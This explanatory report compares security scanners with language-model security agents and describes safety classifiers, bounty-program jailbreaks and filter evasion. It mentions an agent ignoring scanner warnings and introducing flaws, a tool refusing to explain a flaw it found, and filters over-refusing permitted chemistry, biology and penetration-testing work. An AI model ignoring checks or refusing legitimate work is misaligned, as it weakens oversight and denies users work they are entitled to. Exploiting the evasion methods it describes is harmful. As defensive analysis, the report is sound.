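A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, can write thousands of lines of code in an hour. People rarely read all of them, and some contain security flaws. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) compared code that agents and people had added to software projects. A security scanner reported 1.14 times as many problems per line in the agents' code as in the people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones.

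Such scanners use static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Programmers relied on it for decades before language models could write code. Models can now look for flaws too, so a company has to decide whether to use a scanner, a model or both.

### Patterns, data flow and lookups

A pattern rule describes code that is usually dangerous, such as a call to an obsolete encryption function, and the scanner flags every match. Semgrep, a popular scanner with a free version, mostly works this way.

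Data-flow analysis follows data through the program. Its rules list the sources where untrusted input enters, the sinks where such input can do harm, and the cleaning functions that make it safe. The scanner reports a flaw if it finds a path from a source to a sink that passes through no cleaning function. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, turns the code into a database that includes these paths, then runs queries for particular types of flaw. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used CodeQL to compare several models and found that the scanner covered only some of the flaw types under study.

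Most programs use packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. A checker can look up each package's name in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, to confirm that it exists. It can also look up the package's version in a database of known flaws, but it will miss any flaw that isn't listed there.

### A database query built from user input

Suppose a model writes these two lines for a website:

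```python
name = request.args["name"]
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The first line takes a name that a visitor typed, and the second pastes it into a database command. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command, which then returns every user. This is SQL injection. The usual fix is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the name separately, so that the database can't confuse them:

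```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

A pattern rule might flag any call to `execute` that joins strings with a plus sign. It would catch this flaw, but it would also flag a command joined to a fixed table name, which no visitor can change. It would miss the flaw if the programmer built the command on one line and passed it to `execute` on the next. Someone could add a pattern for that case, but not for every way of spreading the same steps over several functions and files.

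Data-flow analysis handles these variations better. It marks `name` as untrusted because the value comes from `request.args`, along with everything the program builds from it. When a marked value reaches `db.execute` as part of the command, the scanner reports a flaw, even if the program reads the value in one file and runs the command in another. It ignores the fixed table name because that didn't come from a visitor.

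Suppose the programmer adds a line, `name = tidy(name)`, between the two. A colleague wrote `tidy`, so the scanner's rules have no entry for it. If the scanner can't determine what `tidy` does, the result depends on how it treats unknown functions.

| Scanner's assumption | `tidy` keeps only letters | `tidy` only trims spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown functions leave data untrusted | false alarm | flaw caught |
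| Unknown functions clean the data | correctly passed | miss |

Adding `tidy` to the list of cleaning functions fixes the false alarm, but someone has to read the function first and decide whether it belongs there. Even a function on the list may not give enough protection. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026; SAST is static analysis for security) gives the example of a website that checks a web address against a pattern of permitted addresses and then decodes it. Decoding can turn an acceptable address into a dangerous one, so the check comes too early. A scanner can confirm that the check ran, but usually not that it still protects the program after decoding. Express, a popular web framework, had a similar flaw in 2024.

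Language models make different mistakes with such code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), Claude models reviewed a program that built a query from user input, much as above, but passed it to a stand-in function that only wrote the text to a log. The models reported SQL injection in all 25 runs, although there was no database to attack. Snyk Code, a data-flow scanner, correctly reported nothing. In another program, Snyk Code missed an injection that was probably real and that the models reported in all 25 runs.

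### Scanners on AI-written code

Security scanners have mostly performed poorly in tests on code written by language models. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people checked AI-written samples, each for one type of flaw, and found that 39% were vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its flags were correct. Semgrep caught 54%, but only 52% of its flags were correct, not far above the 39% expected from random flagging.

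*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that scanners caught between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs on a set of tasks chosen because scanners flag their solutions. But they also flagged most of the secure programs, so a flagged program was only about 1.05 times as likely to be insecure as any other program in the set. On another benchmark, Semgrep caught 32.4% of the exploitable applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote. A scanner's sensitivity on one set of programs is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity on another.

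### Scanners against language models

The most detailed comparison comes from Snyk, which sells the scanner Snyk Code. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner and several AI agents on 20 web applications with 108 known flaws in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. For most flaws, a report counted only if it identified both where the untrusted input enters and where it does harm, each to within two lines. The table gives the results for the scanner and four of the agents.

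| | Flaws found, out of 108 | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 20.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 | 74.5% |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 20.8% |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 12.7% |

Snyk Code's precision is very low, largely because most of its unmatched reports concern types of flaw that the benchmark leaves out. Passwords and keys written directly into the code account for 195 of these reports. Among the types that the benchmark scores, 69% of Snyk Code's reports and 81% of Opus 5's matched a known flaw. The low scores for Codex Security, OpenAI's agent, are partly due to the two-line rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent identified the right file for 80 flaws but often pointed to a line slightly above the dangerous one.

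Anthropic's instructions also made Opus 5 miss flaws. Claude Code's built-in review command tells the model to leave out one type of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Tal and colleagues replaced the command with an ordinary audit prompt and reran 19 of the applications, and Opus 5 found 93 of 105 flaws. It had found 83 with Anthropic's command, and Snyk Code had found 87. Precision fell only from 74.8% to 73.2%, so the instructions meant to prevent false alarms prevented very few, though each version was run only once.

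Together, Snyk Code and Opus 5 found 101 of the 108 flaws in the main test. Snyk Code was better at flaws within a single file. It found all 11 open redirects, which let an attacker send visitors to an address the attacker chooses, while Opus 5 found five. Opus 5 did slightly better on flaws that spread across files. Neither found the other seven flaws, though only four shared misses would be expected if their errors were independent. With the ordinary audit prompt, they again had seven shared misses, when two would be expected. In the earlier measurements on clinical records and invoices, shared misses were close to or below the number expected from independent errors. A scanner and a model still complement each other on code, but may do so less than those measurements suggest.

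Snyk Code took eight minutes to scan all 20 applications and gave identical results in three runs. The AI agents in the table took hours and ran only once. The best evidence on their consistency is the earlier *VulnBench JS 1.0*, in which five configurations of older Claude models reviewed ten small programs five times each. Of the models' findings that Snyk Code had also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. But half of the models' 161 other findings appeared in only one run. Some of those 161 may be real flaws, because the benchmark used Snyk Code's findings as its answer key.

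Newer models have quickly become better at finding security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced flaws into Firefox, OpenSSL and other widely used software. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, while the weakest model found 32.5%. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, missed, and missed four that its predecessor found. The test did not include a scanner or measure precision, so it doesn't show whether these models would raise fewer false alarms than static analysis.

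In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left the code using memory that it had already released. Four models reported instead that the program failed to release the memory. That problem calls for a different fix, so a developer who followed their advice could have left the flaw in place. A test that only checked whether the model had flagged the right file would have counted these misses as successes.

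Small models are less promising. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found false-positive rates of 49% to 90% for small open models and concluded that Bandit, a rule-based scanner, had significant advantages over them. But a scanner without the right rules can do worse than a language model. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free version of Semgrep found none of four known flaws in WordPress plugins, while a language-model method found three, though not in every attempt.

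### A missing permission check

In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The website had given out information without properly checking who was entitled to it, a flaw called broken access control.

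Duarte and colleagues illustrate the problem with a web page that takes an invoice number from the address bar and shows the invoice. The page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them, so a customer can change the number and read someone else's invoice. The query is parameterized, so data-flow analysis finds nothing wrong. The same code would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices, so a general rule is not enough to determine whether a check is missing. The checker has to work out what this particular application should allow.

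They tested several tools on 30 published flaws of this kind. CodeQL and Semgrep found none. A language-model agent that could search the code freely found three, and ABSENTIA, which uses the same model more systematically, found 19. For two of those, ABSENTIA also reported the flaw in the version that developers had already fixed, so a stricter count is 17. Another language model confirmed 51% of ABSENTIA's reports.

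ABSENTIA relies partly on rules written by a model. Applications declare pages and permission checks in different ways, so the model first writes search expressions for each one. ABSENTIA uses these to list every route, or kind of request the application accepts. The applications had a median of 220 routes, and an agent left to itself would read only some of them. For each route, an agent then writes down what should always be true, such as "only the owner can read this invoice", and tries to construct a request that breaks it. Duarte and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to going through the routes individually.

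*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, which leaves the final decision to fixed rules. A model lists each place where a route reads or changes stored data, along with any checks that protect it. A separate program then traces where the values in each check come from and confirms that the check runs before the data is used. The model can raise an alarm by itself but can't dismiss one, because only a check the program has verified can clear an access.

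One example comes from a business-intelligence platform where users can delete the tokens that let other programs log in for them. Before deleting a token, the code checked that it belonged to the user, but the check passed for everyone because the code used the requester's name as the owner's name. The model's output cited the check as proof that the deletion was safe. The checking program rejected this evidence because none of the values in the check came from the stored token.

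On 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, FLINT reported 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone. It also found 112 new, exploitable flaws in popular open-source software. However, its guarantee doesn't cover accesses that the model overlooks, because the program checks only those the model lists and nothing else in the system examines the rest.

### Checks on coding agents' work

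Meta released CodeShield to stop coding agents from producing insecure code. It applies Semgrep rules and text patterns to eight programming languages and covers more than 50 types of flaw, according to Meta's *CodeShield*. It is now part of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that Meta uses in its own products. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that CodeShield had 96% precision and 79% recall on a labeled set of insecure code. These figures are much better than Semgrep's in the hand-checked samples above, perhaps because the test set suited CodeShield's rules. Pattern rules like CodeShield's can't detect a missing permission check.

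When GitHub's Copilot coding agent writes code, CodeQL analyzes it, a second tool looks up new packages in GitHub's database of known flaws, and a third searches for passwords and keys. A language model also reviews the code. If these checks find problems, the agent tries to fix them before it asks a person for a review (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). The checks are free and on by default, but administrators can switch individual checks off, for example when CodeQL takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the three rule-based checks to agents from Anthropic and OpenAI (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). This was probably a simple change, because rule-based checks don't depend on which model wrote the code.

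OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that look for flaws by reasoning about the code. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI launched Codex Security on March 6, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. Codex Security tries to break the permission checks and functions that clean input that it finds in the code. It can copy the relevant lines into a small test program and run them on many unusual inputs, or carry out the full attack on an isolated copy of the software. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a scanner's warning because it proves that the flaw is real.

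Such agents have their own problems. *OpenAI Open Sourced Its Security Scanner* (2026), a set of personal notes, reports that OpenAI's tool found a flaw and then refused to explain it, because the model's safety training treats the explanation as help for an attacker. The tool also doesn't resume a failed scan, so the user has to pay to run it again from the beginning.

Giving a model special instructions and tools can raise or lower the number of flaws it finds. In the test on Firefox and other widely used software, GPT-5.6 sol found 55.8% of the flaws when run in an ordinary coding tool but only 47.5% when run in Codex Security, mostly because it more often reported nothing. The Defending Code harness, a security tool from Anthropic, raised the share of flaws Opus 5.5 found by 7.7 percentage points but typically cost about ten times as much.

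### Should an agent start from a scanner's report?

OpenAI gives three reasons for not having the agent in Codex Security start from a scanner's findings and pick out the real ones. The agent might spend too much time on the parts of the program that the scanner had already examined. It might also accept the scanner's assumptions, such as which functions clean the data, and only confirm or dismiss each finding instead of investigating for itself. Finally, OpenAI wants to measure what the agent can find alone, which is difficult if some findings came from another tool.

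OpenAI adds that static analysis is still good at enforcing coding standards and catching simple flaws. Its position has also softened somewhat, at least for old vulnerability reports. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says users can now have its tools investigate a backlog of these reports.

The makers of static-analysis tools reply that models are too unreliable to work alone. Semgrep (2026) argues that a language model is unpredictable and varies in cost, while a scanner is fast, consistent and certain to cover all the code. It also quotes Anthropic's advice to use both static analysis and AI review, and to "block merges on high-confidence findings". Veracode's *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* warns that a model may miss an SQL injection because it assumes earlier code has made the query safe. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument,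 and CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* lists Veracode among the businesses that Anthropic's product could severely damage.

Snyk's comparison included a small test of OpenAI's concern. Tal and colleagues ran Opus 5 at a lower effort setting and required it to call Snyk Code once. The agent found 80 flaws, compared with 81 without the scanner. Since Snyk Code alone had found 89, the agent apparently left out at least nine flaws that the scanner had reported. It also made fewer reports that matched no known flaw, 17 instead of 24. A company that mainly wants to avoid misses would do better to merge the scanner's and agent's lists than to let the agent choose. But merging the main test's lists from Snyk Code and Opus 5 gives 539 reports, and reviewers with that many to read may start to dismiss them.

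*Codex Security Agent* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement from OpenAI's collection of examples. A model merges a scanner's duplicate alerts, ranks the rest by how easily an attacker could exploit them, and suggests fixes. Ranking is safer than filtering because a real flaw stays on the list even if the model underrates it, although a busy team may never get to the low-ranked alerts.

An agent may also ignore a correct warning. Semgrep admits that Claude introduced two significant vulnerabilities into the company's own code and ignored warnings about both from Semgrep's scanner. The model could consult the scanner through a connection that the company is now replacing with one that runs the scanner automatically. As with the limits on the Toronto laboratory's agent, a check is more dependable when the model can't choose whether to obey it.

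### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes tell programmers to install packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from late 2025 and early 2026 about 40,000 programming tasks each and checked every package name against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Commercial models in 2024 had about the same rate, while open models that year averaged 21.7%.

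If nobody has registered an invented package name, trying to install it only produces an error. But anyone with an email address can register a name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and registers malicious packages under them. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names, so an attacker can reach users of several models at once.

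A program can look up each package name in the registry before it accepts the code. This stops almost all invented names. Of the 2,282 that the models invented, only 25 (1.1%) were in a registry about six months later. Churilov found that at least one of the 25 had contained malware, but did not inspect the contents of most of the others.

This figure makes the check seem more protective than it is. Most of the names it stops would have failed to install anyway, while names an attacker has registered pass. The check is still useful because it removes an invented name from the code before an attacker registers it. Otherwise, the name could stay in a project's installation instructions for months.

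Matching names is difficult here too, because a Python program may import a package under a different name from the one in the registry. A program containing `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, so a simple lookup would search for the wrong name. Churilov's earlier versions counted many correct names of this kind as invented. Fixing this and other errors lowered each model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

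In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a hybrid checker that also examines the names of packages that exist. It first translates import names into package names and looks them up on PyPI. A trained classifier then uses ten features of the name and its registry entry to judge whether a registered package looks suspicious. This second step matters most when someone is trying to make the model fail. The models invented names in at most 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of tasks the researchers designed as bait.

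Known malware is easier to catch because a checker can look up package names in a database of malicious packages. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries have since removed. A lookup would flag these names, but it would miss a malicious package uploaded too recently to be listed. A company that needs stronger protection can use an allowlist of packages that its staff have approved.

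### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database lists publicly reported software flaws, each with an identifier called a CVE number. New entries often lack details that a checker needs, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, until staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology add them. Without the product list, a program that looks up a package by name and version may miss a flaw that is in the database.

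The staff of the National Vulnerability Database have fallen behind on submissions. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. The staff processed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, as saying, "Our ability to keep up is just not there".

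On April 15, 2026, the institute stopped trying to process every entry and began giving priority to the flaws it considers most critical. The rest still appear in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority", but staff have no schedule for adding the missing details. The institute marked entries from before March 2026 that were still waiting as "Not Scheduled". Flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting were never in the backlog, because staff had always processed them first. Users can email the institute to ask it to process a particular entry.

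NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has already provided one. That organization is often the software's maker, which may have a reason to understate the flaw's severity. A company that blocks only packages with "severe" flaws will therefore depend more on scores from the submitters.

The number of submissions will probably keep rising, partly because AI tools such as FLINT are finding many flaws. A company can depend less on the national database by also using others, such as GitHub's. If an entry has no product list, the company's checker could search the entry's description for the package's name and send possible matches to a person, instead of treating the package as safe.

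## Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses ordinary language to describe content that would help someone make a chemical weapon, then trains filters to recognize it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Nobody could list every sentence that would help, whereas a database can list a software flaw by its identifier, even without details.

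### From rules to a filter

The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, cover both permitted and forbidden content. For example, a constitution about chemical weapons permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help acquiring restricted ones. The permitted categories limit false alarms, since a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

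A language model without safety training then writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The developers translate and reword these examples to make them more varied, and add imitation attacks written by a model. Nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand, because the rules determine which ones count as harmful.

Anthropic trains two classifiers on the examples. One reads the user's question, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the finished answer will be harmful. If $p_t$ passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

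For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t).$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. It helps the classifier keep what it already learned about language. During training, the highest score so far in the answer gradually replaces $p_t$, because a single high score is enough to end an answer when the classifier is in use.

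### The 2025 results

The two best-known results from 2025 come from different versions of the filter. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, but none of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have put it in a product.

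The classifier had flagged the answers in one report that seemed to succeed, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing power and raised far fewer false alarms. They ran automated tests using requests about chemical weapons, disguised in ways that the training examples did not include. The chatbot refused 14% of the requests by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased computing use by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so they probably affected students and chemists disproportionately.

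No human attackers tried to adapt to this version during the test. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty program had found one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the prototype, so Anthropic was presumably describing a different program.

### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Each of the original classifiers read only one side of the conversation, so attackers could get a harmful exchange through if the question and the answer each looked harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges.

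In the final version, this first step is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

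$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because two answers may open with the same definition and only one may go on to give forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though that opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and give most weight to the places where the average is highest, so a harmless opening has little effect.

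The table compares the four systems. A "serious hole" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious holes per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
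| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. None found a way to get all eight answers. However, one vulnerability is very little data. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

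The fall in extra computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025, but the rate is just under a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the old pair. Most of the remaining refusals could still be wrong, because real attempts to get help with a weapon are probably much rarer than one exchange in 2,000.

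The errors of the probe and the separate classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks. An operator adding a second learned judge may therefore do better with one that uses different evidence from the first.

### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* identifies the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Constitutional Classifiers. On that model, they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Newer models have filters for more subjects, probably developed from the same method. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with safety classifiers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These classifiers can refuse requests involving cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models,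 attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, or other harms.

A developer can have most refused requests sent automatically to another Claude model, so a false alarm may lead to a weaker answer instead of no answer. Anthropic charges for immediate refusals in the categories where it measures few false alarms, partly to discourage people from attacking the filters at scale. Cyberattacks and "other harms" are not among those categories, which suggests that false alarms are more common there.

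The low refusal rate on Sonnet 4.5 doesn't apply to these broader filters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI called the model's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model".

Anthropic sets the threshold for cybersecurity so that the classifier also blocks some requests the company would prefer to allow. It made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier also blocks penetration testing, in which experts attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. An attacker could type the same request, and the words alone can't show who has permission. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

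### Reading the policy or learning it in advance

Anthropic trains its rules into a filter, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input each time it judges something. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes a similar choice by the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot. They had a deadline, and training a model would have required a large set of examples and later retraining, so they used a single prompt to GPT-4o to check each answer. As a result, they had no evidence-based comparison of the two approaches.

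Special training makes a model better at applying written policies. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was given several policies at once and judged 46.3% of items correctly under all of them, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from. Developers can read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

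In *PAM* (Policy-Aligned Moderation), Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) trained a filter for particular policies. Language models write questions about each rule, then answers that follow or break it. A panel of models scores the answers from 1 to 5, and a small model learns to predict the average score. The small model scores each answer separately on each rule, so an operator can be strict about one rule and lenient about another.

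The next table compares PAM with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, with its reasoning switched on, on four policies. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| | PAM | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Content for children under 13 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Respect for vegan diets | 0.88 | 0.77 |
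| Regional cultural norms | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Limits on medical advice | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Seconds per item | 0.01 | 1.17 |

PAM is far faster than gpt-oss-safeguard, but neither model is consistently more accurate. On seven public safety tests, PAM averaged 0.83 and gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 0.81. PAM's training data included examples from the same collections as two of these tests, but PAM still leads when those two are left out.

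The wording of a policy may matter as much as the choice of model. PAM's score differed from the average human rating by more than two points in 0.8% of the vegan cases and 10.3% of the cultural ones. In many of these cases, the human raters also disagreed with one another.

Sharma and colleagues found a clearer advantage for training. Their classifiers blocked more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a judge, added fewer refusals, and cost less to run. They had many training examples on one narrow subject, which suits training well.

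### Changing the rules later

Changing a trained filter takes much longer than editing a written policy, because developers must generate new examples, retrain the filter, reset the threshold and test the result. Fatehkia and colleagues accept this delay because they expect policies to change rarely. This expectation is reasonable for a vegan recipe service, but less so for a company that faces new kinds of cyberattack every month.

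Changing the policy a judge reads or retraining a classifier can affect cases that nobody had in mind. Suppose the operator of a cleaning chatbot adds a rule against instructions for producing toxic gas. A judge that reads the policy might start blocking warnings not to mix bleach and ammonia. A retrained classifier might do the same, or change its verdict on something unrelated, because all its verdicts depend on the same weights. By contrast, adding a pair to a drug-interaction table normally affects only outputs that mention both drugs.

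In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that a new classifier for Fable 5 would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A month earlier, the company had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as it refined its classifiers to deal with new threats.

Overall accuracy can hide such shifts. If an update corrects 60 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 60 new ones, accuracy stays the same although 120 verdicts have changed. Operators can run the old and new versions of the filter on saved outputs and read every case where the verdicts differ.

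Operators also need to find harms that their rules don't yet cover. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation just after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, but the assessment comes too late to block that reply. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another learned judge, so it doesn't count misuse that both missed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed and to improve its other classifiers.

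Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting meant for internal use disabled the biology classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. The setting also disabled logging, so the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Users had little reason to report that refusals were missing, as with the hospital alerts that stopped appearing. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing, which is fairly reassuring, though the search could have missed some.

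### Deliberate evasion

A list that works well on ordinary users can fail completely against someone who wants to get past it. Let $L$ be the set of wordings on a blocklist, and let $u(w)$ be the share of ordinary users with a dangerous request who choose wording $w$. The list catches

$$\sum_{w \in L} u(w)$$

of their requests, which might be 95% if it includes all the common names. An attacker can choose any wording, so one that is missing from the list is enough. Adding that wording closes the gap for good, but human language offers many others, and a looser match will stop more harmless text.

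A learned filter can recognize a reworded request that it has never seen, especially if its training included many rewordings. But this ability has limits. In FoodGuardBench, general-purpose judges caught only 55.80% of disguised malicious questions about food. Nobody can list a learned filter's mistakes in advance. An engineer can see what a blocklist is missing by reading it, but has to attack a classifier to find its gaps, and attackers may find different ones.

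Even a low miss rate gives a persistent attacker a good chance of a single success. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator can suspend an account after repeated refusals. One success may also be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. For ten steps, the chance of getting every answer in detail is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The chance is higher if the attacker can retry failed steps or use one method for all of them, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

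Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

A model that judges text by written instructions may also follow instructions planted in that text. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models break a rule set by the operator. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model followed the operator's rule 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. These tests used the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against, so the rates may differ when they work as judges.

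Rewording helps an attacker much less against a fixed rule on a structured action. Suppose a medical chatbot can order a drug only by filling in a form with a drug code, a number and a unit, and a program rejects any dose above the maximum. An attacker may persuade the chatbot that an overdose is safe, but the pharmacy acts on the form, and the program still rejects the dose. Researchers seem to have published little about how well such rules resist attack. A badly designed form can also leave gaps. A box for free-text instructions makes rewording useful again, and a limit on each order doesn't prevent several orders from adding up to an overdose.

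Such a rule also needs an action to check. A program can check the dose field in a pharmacy order and stop the order before anyone fills it, but instructions for making a weapon have no such field and can do harm as soon as the wrong person reads them.

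## Language models that supply facts to a formal rule checker

Unlike a pharmacy order, most text has no fields for a program to check, but a language model can read the text and fill in such fields. In this kind of hybrid checker, the model records simple facts and a separate program applies the rules to them. The program gives the verdict, which depends on the facts the model records.

### From a dinner order to a proof

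Suppose someone with a fish allergy asks an AI agent to order dinner for at most $30. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking whether agents respect such requests.

FormalJudge first uses a language model to split the request into narrow questions, such as what the order costs and whether it contains an allergen. It then answers each question from the agent's records. Ordinary code reads prices and other structured data, and a language model answers the rest. Next, the system writes the facts and rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. The two rules for the dinner are

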